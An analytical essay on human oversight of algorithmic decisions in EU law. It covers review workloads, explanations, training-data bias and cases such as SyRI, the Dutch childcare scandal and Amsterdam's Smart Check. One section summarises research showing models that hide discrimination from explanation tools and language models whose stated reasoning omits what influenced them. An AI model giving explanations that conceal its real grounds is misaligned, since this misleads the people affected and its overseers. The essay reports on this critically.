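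The benefit of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The loan officer in the earlier example corrects 40% of the software's 500 errors in 10,000 cases and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions, which leaves 490 errors. Suppose an equally good colleague also judges every file independently. If either of them can overturn the software alone, they correct 320 errors but wrongly overturn 376 correct decisions. The bank ends up with 556 errors, more than the software makes without them. If both must agree to overturn a decision, they correct only 80 errors and wrongly overturn four correct decisions, which leaves 424 errors.

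They would also disagree about 612 files. If a third person resolved all of these correctly, only 184 errors would remain. No one would get them all right, but the calculation shows why the checklist calls for a documented way to settle disagreements. The calculation assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but both may misjudge the same misleading file. The second may also defer to the first, though the EDPS considers this risk smaller if neither knows the other's decision.

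### 300 files in seven hours

The checklist includes a maximum workload but gives no figure. Suppose a welfare office gives one reviewer 300 files for a seven-hour day. She has 84 seconds for each file if she takes no breaks. That may be enough to read the software's recommendation and glance at the file, but it is too little to telephone a claimant.

At ten minutes per file, the same work takes 50 hours. One reviewer can handle 42 files a day, so the office needs eight people.

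Sampling by risk leaves reviewers with fewer cases to read. Suppose the software recommends cutting or stopping the benefit in 50 of the 300 cases and continuing it unchanged in the other 250. Reviewers would read all 50 and a random tenth of the rest, for a total of 75 cases.

| Arrangement | Files read | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files, 84 seconds each | 300 | 7 | 1 |
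| All files, ten minutes each | 300 | 50 | 8 |
| All proposed cuts and one in ten of the rest, ten minutes each | 75 | 12.5 | 2 |

With sampling, the office needs six fewer reviewers, but nobody reads 225 of the files each day. If the software is wrong in 5% of them, about eleven mistakes a day go unnoticed, such as continuing to pay a claimant too little. The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect and may miss errors that affect particular groups. It recommends samples that represent different groups, and more checks where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. The office would also need a legal basis under Article 22 of the GDPR if it left the unread cases to software, because continuing a benefit arguably has a legal effect too.

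The sample is still useful for supervision. In twenty working days, reviewers would read 500 of the cases where the software proposed no change. At an error rate of 5%, they should find about 25 mistakes if they catch them all, so the office would probably notice if the rate doubled.

Ten minutes is an assumption, which the office could test by planting errors and comparing how many its staff catch in 84 seconds, five minutes and ten minutes. It should do this before it buys the software, because the reviewers' salaries are part of the cost. If it can pay only one reviewer and cannot justify leaving files unread, the people in command should use the software for fewer cases or not at all.

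### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose a loan officer reviews the woman's file, but the bank still refuses her because of her namesake's debt. The bank is responsible to her as the controller, and *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* treats the bank's reviewers as its agents. She does not have to prove which employee made the mistake, and the bank cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the officer.

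Inside the bank, responsibility should depend on what each person could control. The EDPS checklist calls for a root-cause analysis after a failure, so that the reviewer is not made a scapegoat, or "moral crumple zone". If the officer had ten minutes, saw that the debtor had a different date of birth and signed anyway, the fault is largely hers. If her manager gave her 300 files, the fault is largely the manager's. If the manager had asked for more staff and the board refused, the board should answer for the result. EU law regulates the organisation and mostly leaves the division of responsibility within it to employment law and the employer's own rules.

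More than one party can be at fault. American investigators found that the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, they also found that Uber's system did not adequately ensure that she was paying attention.

The provider answers for the software's design and for the instructions it gives the bank. If the provider knew that the system confuses people with the same name and did not tell the bank, the officer could hardly have looked for the problem. Under the AI Act, the bank can also become the provider, for example if it turns a general AI system into a credit-scoring tool. Since July 2026, the text on EUR-Lex has specified that the original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical documentation and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if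 it has clearly ruled out its system being changed into a high-risk one.

### Care, hearing and reasons in public bodies

Public authorities have further duties that a private bank does not. When they apply EU law, good administration requires them to hear people, give reasons, and examine each case carefully and impartially. These duties are much older than the AI Act and apply whether or not the authority uses software.

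A case from 1991 fits automated decisions well. The Commission had refused to let a university in Munich import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, relying on a group of experts whose opinion it always followed. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid because nothing showed that the experts knew the relevant scientific fields, the university had not been able to put its case to them, and the Commission had not given adequate reasons. By the same logic, a welfare office that always follows a fraud score should have to show that the software is suitable for the task.

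The duty of care also makes the 84-second review legally doubtful. An official who has no time to read a claimant's letter has not examined her case carefully, even if the software's recommendation is correct. The right to be heard is stricter than Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which allows the hearing to take place after the decision. A public authority must normally hear the claimant before it stops her benefit, rather than let software stop the payment and wait for her to complain.

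In a chapter of *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (Hofmann and Pflücke, 2024), Oriol Mir identifies three changes that administrative procedure needs when authorities use algorithms. Authorities should inform the people concerned and the public about their systems, follow a principle of human oversight, and carry out impact assessments before and after they automate. The later assessment gives the people in command a reason to revisit their decision, whereas under Article 27 a review depends on whether the deployer thinks anything has changed.

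Under the duty to give reasons, the head of the office must be able to explain why it uses the software, and the official must explain why this claimant loses her benefit. "The system classified you as high risk" contains no reasons that the claimant could contest or a judge could review. An official who cannot find out which records led to the classification cannot give a better explanation, however much time she has.

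## What would human command require of the algorithm?

A loan officer can justify a refusal only with reasons that the software shows her. For people to be in command of a decision, someone at the bank must be able to defend it to the applicant and, if necessary, to a judge. The requirements for the software follow from what that person needs to justify the decision. Some of them are already law, though no EU law lists them under the name "human command".

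| Demand on the software | Why the person needs it | Existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible grounds | She cannot defend a refusal if she does not know what led to it | The GDPR, for solely automated decisions; public bodies' duty to give reasons |
| Stable and recorded behaviour | She may have to defend a March decision in November, after two software updates | The ban on self-learning criteria in passenger screening; logging duties for high-risk AI from December 2027 |
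| Signals of uncertainty | She should not present a weak estimate as a firm one | From December 2027, high-risk AI must come with accuracy figures, but not for each case |
| Referral of unusual cases | Past records say little about people unlike those in them | No general duty |
| Override and stop | If she cannot change the result, she can only announce it | Article 14 of the AI Act, from December 2027 |

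Besides the scores, the bank has to keep a record of the model version and the data it used, so that it can rerun the woman's file and get 41 again. An override also has to reach every place that uses the score. If the officer grants the loan but the department that sets credit card limits still receives the score of 41, the override has corrected only one of the score's effects.

### What an explanation must contain

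The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives the fullest account of intelligible grounds in EU law. It is the case of the woman whom a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract for insufficient credit. Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her credit, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to, even though the company had told her nothing more. When she challenged this, a Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also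 disclose other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU set a different standard under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which lets a person subject to a solely automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company must give her a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she could not readily understand either. The complexity of the company's software does not excuse it from this duty. The Court suggested that it might suffice to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

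The Court derived this standard from the right to contest a decision, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. But an explanation that is easy to understand can still be false. The Vienna court had worried about this because the applicant had been refused despite a good score. The company must now explain that discrepancy, though the applicant will usually need an authority or a court to find out whether the explanation is true.

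A company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A bank might therefore keep its exact weights from competitors while the applicant learns that she was refused the loan because of a debt. The procedure is slow, and the Court's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian court first ruled in the customer's favour.

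### A risk model that no judge could check

In the SyRI case, the Dutch government kept its model secret even from the judges. SyRI could draw on 17 categories of records, including work, tax and housing data. The model gave points for each sign of possible fraud, more for less probable signs, and produced a potential hit only if the total reached a cut-off.

The government told The Hague District Court (2020) that SyRI only used a "simple decision tree" to compare existing records and did not learn by itself. It would not disclose the risk indicators, because people might adapt their behaviour to them. The court said it could not tell whether the government's description of SyRI was correct. It also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report when nobody could verify the steps that led to it.

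Officials did check the hits for errors. The court considered this insufficient, partly because their method for making the final selection was also secret. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would make links based on bias, such as bias against people with a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background. Because the court could not examine how the model worked, it could not judge whether the officials' check removed that risk.

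The government's worry is reasonable. If renting several lock-up garages raises suspicion, a fraudster who knows this will rent them under another name. But this is a much stronger reason to keep the indicators from the public than from a judge. The court did not object to risk profiles as such, and it left open the possibility of secrecy if other legal safeguards compensated for it. One such safeguard might be an independent body that tests the model in confidence. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case.

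### An algorithm as a legal rule

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, developed a more general principle in two 2019 rulings on the education ministry's use of software to assign teachers to posts across the country. The ministry could not show why some experienced teachers ended up hundreds of kilometres from home in areas they had never requested, while colleagues with less seniority got the places they wanted.

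In its April ruling no. 2270, the Consiglio di Stato (2019) treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. The rule must be *conoscibile*, or knowable, in every respect, including who wrote it, how they developed it, what it prioritises and which data count. The authority has to translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. Judges must be able to review the whole process, from the design of the software to the data that officials enter. It was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts, and this defect was enough in itself to invalidate the procedure.

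The court's approach comes close to human command without a human in the loop. The court welcomed software that sorts large numbers of applications by objective criteria with no human intervention. Officials exercise their discretion when they design the algorithm, and they must keep testing and updating it. Designers also face a demanding requirement that the algorithm provide a reasonable solution for every possible case, however improbable.

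In its December ruling, no. 8472, the Consiglio di Stato (2019) did require a human contribution that can check, confirm or refute the automated result. It also rejected suppliers' confidentiality as a defence, because a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires. The teachers in the April case had also proved specific breaches of the law, but in December the lack of transparency was enough, because the ministry had assumed without demonstrating that its software followed the law.

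Other courts and the legislature have built on these rulings. According to the legal publisher Chambers, a court in Naples applied the requirement in 2022 to an agency that had used an algorithm to recalculate farm payments and demanded some of the money back. The 2023 Public Contracts Code adopted the court's principles for procurement (Galetta and D'Ancona, *Italy*, 2026). Under Italy's AI law of September 2025, the person who decides remains solely responsible when a public body uses AI.

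Galetta and D'Ancona read the case law as giving citizens access to the source code as well as an explanation, which is more than the CJEU requires of a company. The teacher needs the explanation to understand why she has to move to another province, and an expert can use the source code to check whether that explanation is true. Galetta and D'Ancona also point out that software with fixed rules and machine learning raise quite different problems. The ministry could have written out its rule for assigning posts, but a neural network may contain no rule short enough to write out.

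### A scorecard with five entries

Some models are interpretable by design, which means that people can directly read the table that produces the score. Suppose the woman's bank uses this model and lends to anyone with at least 50 points.

| Factor | Her entry | Her points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income after fixed costs | €900 | 12 | 30 |
| Time in current job | Two years | 8 | 20 |
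| Instalments on earlier loans | All paid on time | 20 | 20 |
| Credit applications in the past year | Four | 1 | 10 |
| Unpaid debts | One | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | | **41** | **100** |

Without the debt, she would have 61 points and get the loan, so she only has to show that the debt belongs to her namesake.

The table also shows that she would have nine more points, exactly enough, if she had made no other applications for credit. This entry is correct, but she can still contest it. She was comparing offers, and she may ask why the bank penalises careful customers. A loan officer can correct the debt, but someone more senior has to defend or change the rule on applications. Neither can tell from the table whether people who apply four times default more often. To find out, the bank has to test the scorecard on many borrowers.

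In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a scorecard that lets people calculate their new score themselves, as Fiedler (2026) reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. The new score uses twelve criteria instead of about 100, but Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, writes that journalists have found further models alongside it, including a separate score for mortgages. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) calls these scores "invisible". Being able to understand the new score helps an applicant only if her lender uses that score. SCHUFA has rejected the criticism that it lacks transparency, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

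Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, as Schaaf (2026) writes in *Schufa*. From the same date, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers the right to ask a lender for an explanation and human review if the lender used automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, even if a person made the final decision.

### Explanations produced afterwards

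A neural network may combine income, job and debts in ways that no short table can capture. The bank can still use separate software to explain the decision afterwards. One common method makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the woman's file, records the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple points table to the results. The table approximates how the model treats files like hers.

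The approximation can be wrong, because it did not produce the score. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, named after two popular explanation methods. They built models that discriminated by race on real files but not on the artificial copies that the methods use. The explanations pointed to harmless factors.

Another method searches for the smallest change that would have led to a loan. The bank can test the result by making that change in the applicant's data and running the real model again. The CJEU suggested something close to this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But a true explanation can still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. If the bank tells the woman that she would have got the loan with €300 more income a month, she may never learn that there is a debt on her file. An explanation should therefore begin with the data the model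 used.

### More trust without better scrutiny

Explanations do not necessarily make human reviewers more critical. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice as they classified product reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. Participants were more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was correct.

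Readable models can have a similar effect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

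Both experiments tested people in the position of the loan officer. The applicant has more reason to read an explanation closely, and she knows things about herself that the officer does not. The same sentence about an unpaid debt might reassure the officer that the score is sound but alert the applicant to the mistake. This is a good reason to send applicants an explanation with every refusal, and to let officers read the file before they see the explanation.

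Language models raise a further problem. An employer can ask one why it rejected a CV and get a fluent answer that does not describe what produced the rejection. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023) reports a test in which models saw sample questions whose right answer was always option A, then chose A too often on new questions. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the accuracy of one model, GPT-3.5, fell by about 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned what had influenced the model.

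Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into the questions they gave models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

An employer that passes on such a paragraph cannot be sure that it describes the principles "actually applied", as the CJEU requires. But the employer can test the stated reason. If the paragraph gives a gap in the CV as the reason, the employer can remove the gap and rerun the CV several times, since the output may vary. If the model still rejects the candidate, the gap was not decisive.

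### When a case should go to a person

A score of 41 does not show how reliable it is. The bank may have records of thousands of borrowers who resemble one applicant but only a few dozen who resemble another, perhaps because she recently moved from abroad. The software could show a range with each score. A range of 38 to 44 lies clearly below the cut-off of 50, but a range of 30 to 52 includes it, so a person should decide. The software could also flag applicants who are unlike anyone in the bank's records.

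Referral can make review more effective. In the earlier example, a bank's software gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and the bank's officer corrects 40% of the errors but overturns 2% of the correct decisions. When she reviews every file, 490 errors remain. If the software instead refers only the 1,000 least certain cases to her, and these contain half of all the errors, she corrects 100 of the 250 errors and wrongly overturns 15 of the 750 correct decisions. That leaves 415 errors, although she reads only a tenth of the files. She would probably do even better if she spent the time she saves on the referred cases.

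However, nobody looks at the 250 errors in the other 9,000 files, and the woman's file could easily be among them. The software may predict precisely how people with unpaid debts behave, but this does not help her because the debt is not hers. The bank therefore needs signals about the quality of its data as well as the certainty of its predictions. It could, for instance, refer every applicant to whom it has linked a debt by name without a matching date of birth.

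Referral can also help some groups more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) found that when models abstain from uncertain predictions, average accuracy can rise while accuracy gaps between groups widen. The bank would have to compare error rates between groups among the cases it does not refer.

### Exclude opaque models, or test them?

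Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. She makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful entries, such as income, age or previous convictions. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, an American risk score.

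London (2019) defends opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it was effective. He would likewise judge medical software by its tested accuracy and reliability. On this view, banning opaque models harms patients whenever the readable alternative makes more mistakes.

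Whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones depends on which models researchers compare. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 0.77. The researchers still rejected the network because a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, and they feared that the network had learned this too. Asthma patients survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues later built a more flexible readable model that also scored about 0.86, slightly better than the opaque models they compared it with.

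In lending, Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*. Several predicted defaults significantly better than logistic regression, the industry standard. So a bank that insists on a traditional scorecard may predict defaults less accurately.

Suppose the scorecard makes 550 errors in 10,000 decisions and an opaque model makes 500. If half of the scorecard's errors are wrongful refusals, 275 applicants have reason to complain. The two systems would leave the same number of errors uncorrected if the scorecard's clearer reasons helped 50 more people get a mistake corrected, which is fewer than one in five of the 275. The bank could run a trial to find out whether the clearer reasons help that many.

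Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. This rule fits human command well. Her milder alternative would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. EU law contains no such general rule, but the people who approve a system could ask for this comparison before they buy.

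The comparison with aspirin works less well for loans and benefits. Testing and audit show how often a model is wrong, but a claimant who loses her benefit is entitled to reasons that concern her. Opaque models are easier to justify where they only point people to evidence. If software marks a spot on a scan, a doctor can take a tissue sample and base the diagnosis on that. Similarly, a welfare office could let an opaque model choose which files its staff examine, and stop a benefit only on the evidence they find. The office would still have to justify whom it investigates, which the Dutch government could not do for SyRI.

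## What would human command require of training data?

An official using a readable model can see which entries raised a claimant's risk score, but not why those entries came to count as signs of fraud, because that depends on thousands of old files she does not have. If earlier investigators scrutinised one group more closely than another, a model trained on their records will repeat the pattern, even though each file that reaches her may look suspicious for good reasons.

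### Two groups with the same amount of fraud

Suppose a welfare office has 5,000 claimants in group A and 5,000 in group B, and the two groups live in different districts. In each group, 100 people commit fraud. Investigators have always picked claimants at random within a district, but they have audited 10% of group A and 30% of group B. Assume they detect fraud whenever they audit someone who has committed it.

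| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People who commit fraud | 100 | 100 |
| Audits | 500 | 1,500 |
| Frauds found | 10 | 30 |
| Frauds found per 1,000 claimants | 2 | 6 |
| Frauds found per 100 audits | 2 | 2 |
| Honest claimants audited | 490 | 1,470 |

The office trains a model on all 10,000 records and treats everyone without a proven fraud as honest. In those records, fraud is three times as common in B as in A, so people in B get higher scores. The office then divides next year's 2,000 audits based on the scores, with 500 for A and 1,500 for B. It again finds about 10 frauds in A and 30 in B, which seems to confirm the model.

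A reviewer who opens a flagged file from B might find irregular wages and a missing payslip, and reasonably pass the case on. She cannot see from the file that a claimant in A with the same wages stayed below the cut-off, and she never sees the files of the 90 undetected fraudsters in A. Baldini, in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, likewise finds that overseers often struggle to detect subtle or systematic bias.

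Someone can find the fault by dividing the number of frauds found by the number of audits, which gives two per hundred in both groups. The office can calculate this rate only if it kept a record of everyone it audited, including those who turned out to be honest.

This comparison works only because the investigators chose whom to audit at random within each group. Suppose they had audited people in A only after tip-offs and found 40 frauds in 500 audits. At eight per hundred, A would look four times as risky as B, although fraud is equally common in both. The office should therefore reserve some audits for claimants drawn at random. A thousand random audits in each group would find about 20 frauds in each. Chance might produce 15 and 25 instead, but very rarely 10 and 30. A hundred audits in each group would find about two frauds in each, too few to compare the groups reliably. Random audits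 bother people whom nobody suspects, so the office should make them no more intrusive than the test requires.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning model to select applications for childcare benefits for officials to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they developed it by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score.

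One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) records that the tax authorities included it because of findings from earlier checks. As in the audit example, earlier findings about a group became a reason to check that group more. The data protection authority held that this use of nationality, from March 2016 to October 2018, was unnecessary and discriminatory. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other ways of handling nationality data. The minister admitted that the indicator had lacked a proper objective basis.

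Civil servants reviewed the applications with the highest scores and could label them fraudulent. Amnesty International reports that nobody told them why a score was high. They could see a late payment or a missing signature, but not that foreign nationality had helped raise the score. Because the system approved low-scoring applications automatically, they had no similar files from Dutch parents to compare.

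Officials also singled out foreigners without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that, in a separate case about a fraud blacklist, an internal investigation found that tax staff had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of risk. Switching the model off would not have corrected the records that such practices produced, and a new model trained on those records could have learned the same bias.

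The model was only one cause of the scandal. The authorities also demanded large repayments over small mistakes, and had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection. The government resigned in January 2021, and the compensation scheme now has a budget of €11.3 billion, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The courts are still dealing with the consequences. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a parliamentary question by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), cites a judgment published in November 2026 that holds the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

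### What people in command have to decide

Before training a model, someone has to choose which past decisions to treat as correct. If a welfare office classes every missing signature as an incorrect application, its model will flag people who struggle with forms, even if the office calls the result a fraud score. Counting only court-confirmed fraud would be stricter but would leave few examples.

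Later corrections can be unreliable too. By the end of 2025, the Dutch compensation office had assessed all of its more than 69,000 applications, according to a government letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publications site. But Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports, citing sources of the newspaper NRC, that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Using the compensation decisions to correct the old fraud labels would introduce new errors.

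The people in command also have to ask who is missing from the data. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. It could fill this gap by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants below its credit-score cut-off and accepting the losses.

Training data can still reveal a protected trait, such as ethnic origin, after the trait itself is deleted. Postcodes, browsing history and purchases can all serve as proxies for it, as Popescu Ljungholm notes. One check is to have a second model predict ethnic origin from the remaining entries. If its predictions are accurate, proxies remain, and someone must decide whether each is useful enough to keep.

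Such problems can be visible before launch. Rotterdam dropped a welfare fraud model in 2023 after journalists showed that it was biased and that migrant mothers in deprived areas were among those hit hardest. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have found the bias beforehand by examining the categories built into the model. Rotterdam had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

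Training data also need an age limit. The Dutch population register stopped recording new second nationalities for Dutch citizens in January 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authorities still held such entries for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. They finished deleting them only in June 2020. Records can also go out of date when the rules change. If an office simplifies its application form, a model trained on the old form may keep flagging people for mistakes they can no longer make. Testing the model only on the latest year's cases would reveal this problem.

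Finally, the office has to decide whether to use its reviewers' decisions as training data. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 claimants and a hurried reviewer confirms 60 of the flags. If the office adds her decisions to the records, the next version will learn from 60 errors recorded as confirmed by a person. This is a realistic worry, because people have followed biased recommendations in experiments. The office could train only on cases where investigators found evidence independent of the score, and have staff judge a sample of files without seeing the score.

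### Article 10 of the AI Act

From December 2027, Article 10 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to address several of these decisions. Their data governance must cover where the data came from, how people labelled them, what they are supposed to measure and what is missing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and setting for which the provider intends the system.

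Providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. The Act requires this especially "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as happens in the welfare office's second year of audits.

In the audit example, Article 10 would help most by making the provider state its assumption that an unaudited claimant is honest. The requirement for representative data would help less, because the records cover every claimant in both groups and so look representative. The problem is how often the office checked each group, which an outside supplier may never learn. The office would have to tell the supplier, but Article 26 makes a deployer responsible only for the input data it controls. If the office develops the model itself, it is the provider and has all these duties.

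### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Testing whether a model disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing who belongs to it. But ethnic origin is sensitive data, which the GDPR generally bars organisations from using. Sex, age and nationality fall outside this restriction, so organisations can test for bias on those grounds under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to counter bias. The July 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A bank can now use such data to test purchased software for bias. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare for Article 10.

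Use of the data must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
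6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 for the standard of strict necessity to stay, the National Law Review reports. Their caution is understandable, since officials like those who investigated every Ghanaian applicant could do great harm with a list of claimants by ethnic origin. But the extended permission creates no duty to test, so a deployer that would rather not know how its software treats minorities can choose not to use the data, unless another law requires it to test. Human command would require the people who approve a system to order the test or explain in writing why they did not.

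### When does a difference become discrimination?

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. A bank that deducts points for ethnic origin does this, and the law allows very few exceptions. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with the trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The recruitment software that ranked many mothers lower for gaps in their CVs is a likely example. The employer could defend it only by showing that the gaps matter for the job and that no less harmful criterion would work as well.

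Proxies can make it hard to tell direct from indirect discrimination. In *CHEZ*, a Bulgarian case from 2015, an electricity company had mounted its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to ethnic origin. By the same reasoning, a bank that marks down applicants from a postcode because it distrusts the minority living there may discriminate directly. If it marks them down only because the postcode predicts default in its model, the case looks more like indirect discrimination.

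The ban on indirect discrimination concerns effects, so Popescu Ljungholm goes too far in writing that the law regulates inputs while the harm occurs through outputs. It is harder to say how large an effect must be to count. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men but 68.9% of women met a British condition for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not look considerable, but added that a smaller one could count if it persisted for a long time. No developer can turn this standard into a single number for software to check.

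The law also does not specify what to measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications from group X contain serious errors, and 200 of 1,000 from group Y. Software catches 80% of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. These rates are the same for both groups, but the software flags 170 applications from X and 240 from Y. Of those flagged, 53% from X are correct, compared with 33% from Y. Where the groups' underlying rates differ, equalising one measure generally makes another unequal. Popescu Ljungholm points out that EU discrimination law gives no guidance on which measure should prevail, and that the AI Act requires testing for bias but does not settle this either.

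Statistics can still help people who sue. In a 2007 case about Roma pupils in Czech schools, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that statistics may establish an initial presumption of discrimination. But a refused applicant knows only her own result, so she depends on the bank or authority to produce figures for whole groups.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam designed Smart Check, a welfare model, with the childcare scandal in mind. It was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which applications go to investigators. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and previous benefits. The city chose a readable type of model and left out nationality, sex and age.

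The first version was biased all the same. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for it:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

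Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The figures imply that officials had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. No fairness measure can show whether that difference was real or came from how officials had chosen and judged the cases.

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data so that applicants with non-Western nationalities whom investigators had found worth investigating counted for less, and comparable Western applicants counted for more. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

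In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Part of this may have been chance in such a small pilot, but the project manager said the city could not definitely rule out discrimination. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying those who warranted investigation. One likely reason is that officials had labelled over half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

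According to the city's entry on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's site, an employee checked the flagged applications. The employee could read a bank statement and clear an applicant, but could not tell from it that the model flagged women too often. The city's analysts could detect this by comparing groups, but only for the groups they thought to compare. They had not looked at parents. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart also warned that a model could look fair to migrants as a whole and still disadvantage migrant women.

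The return of the bias also exposes a weakness in Article 4a. If Amsterdam had used data on ethnic origin, it would have had to delete the data once it believed it had corrected the bias, then collect them again to discover that the correction had failed. The article also bars other parties, including outside auditors, from accessing the data. Lighthouse Reports got around a similar limit by designing tests for the city to run and receiving only the totals.

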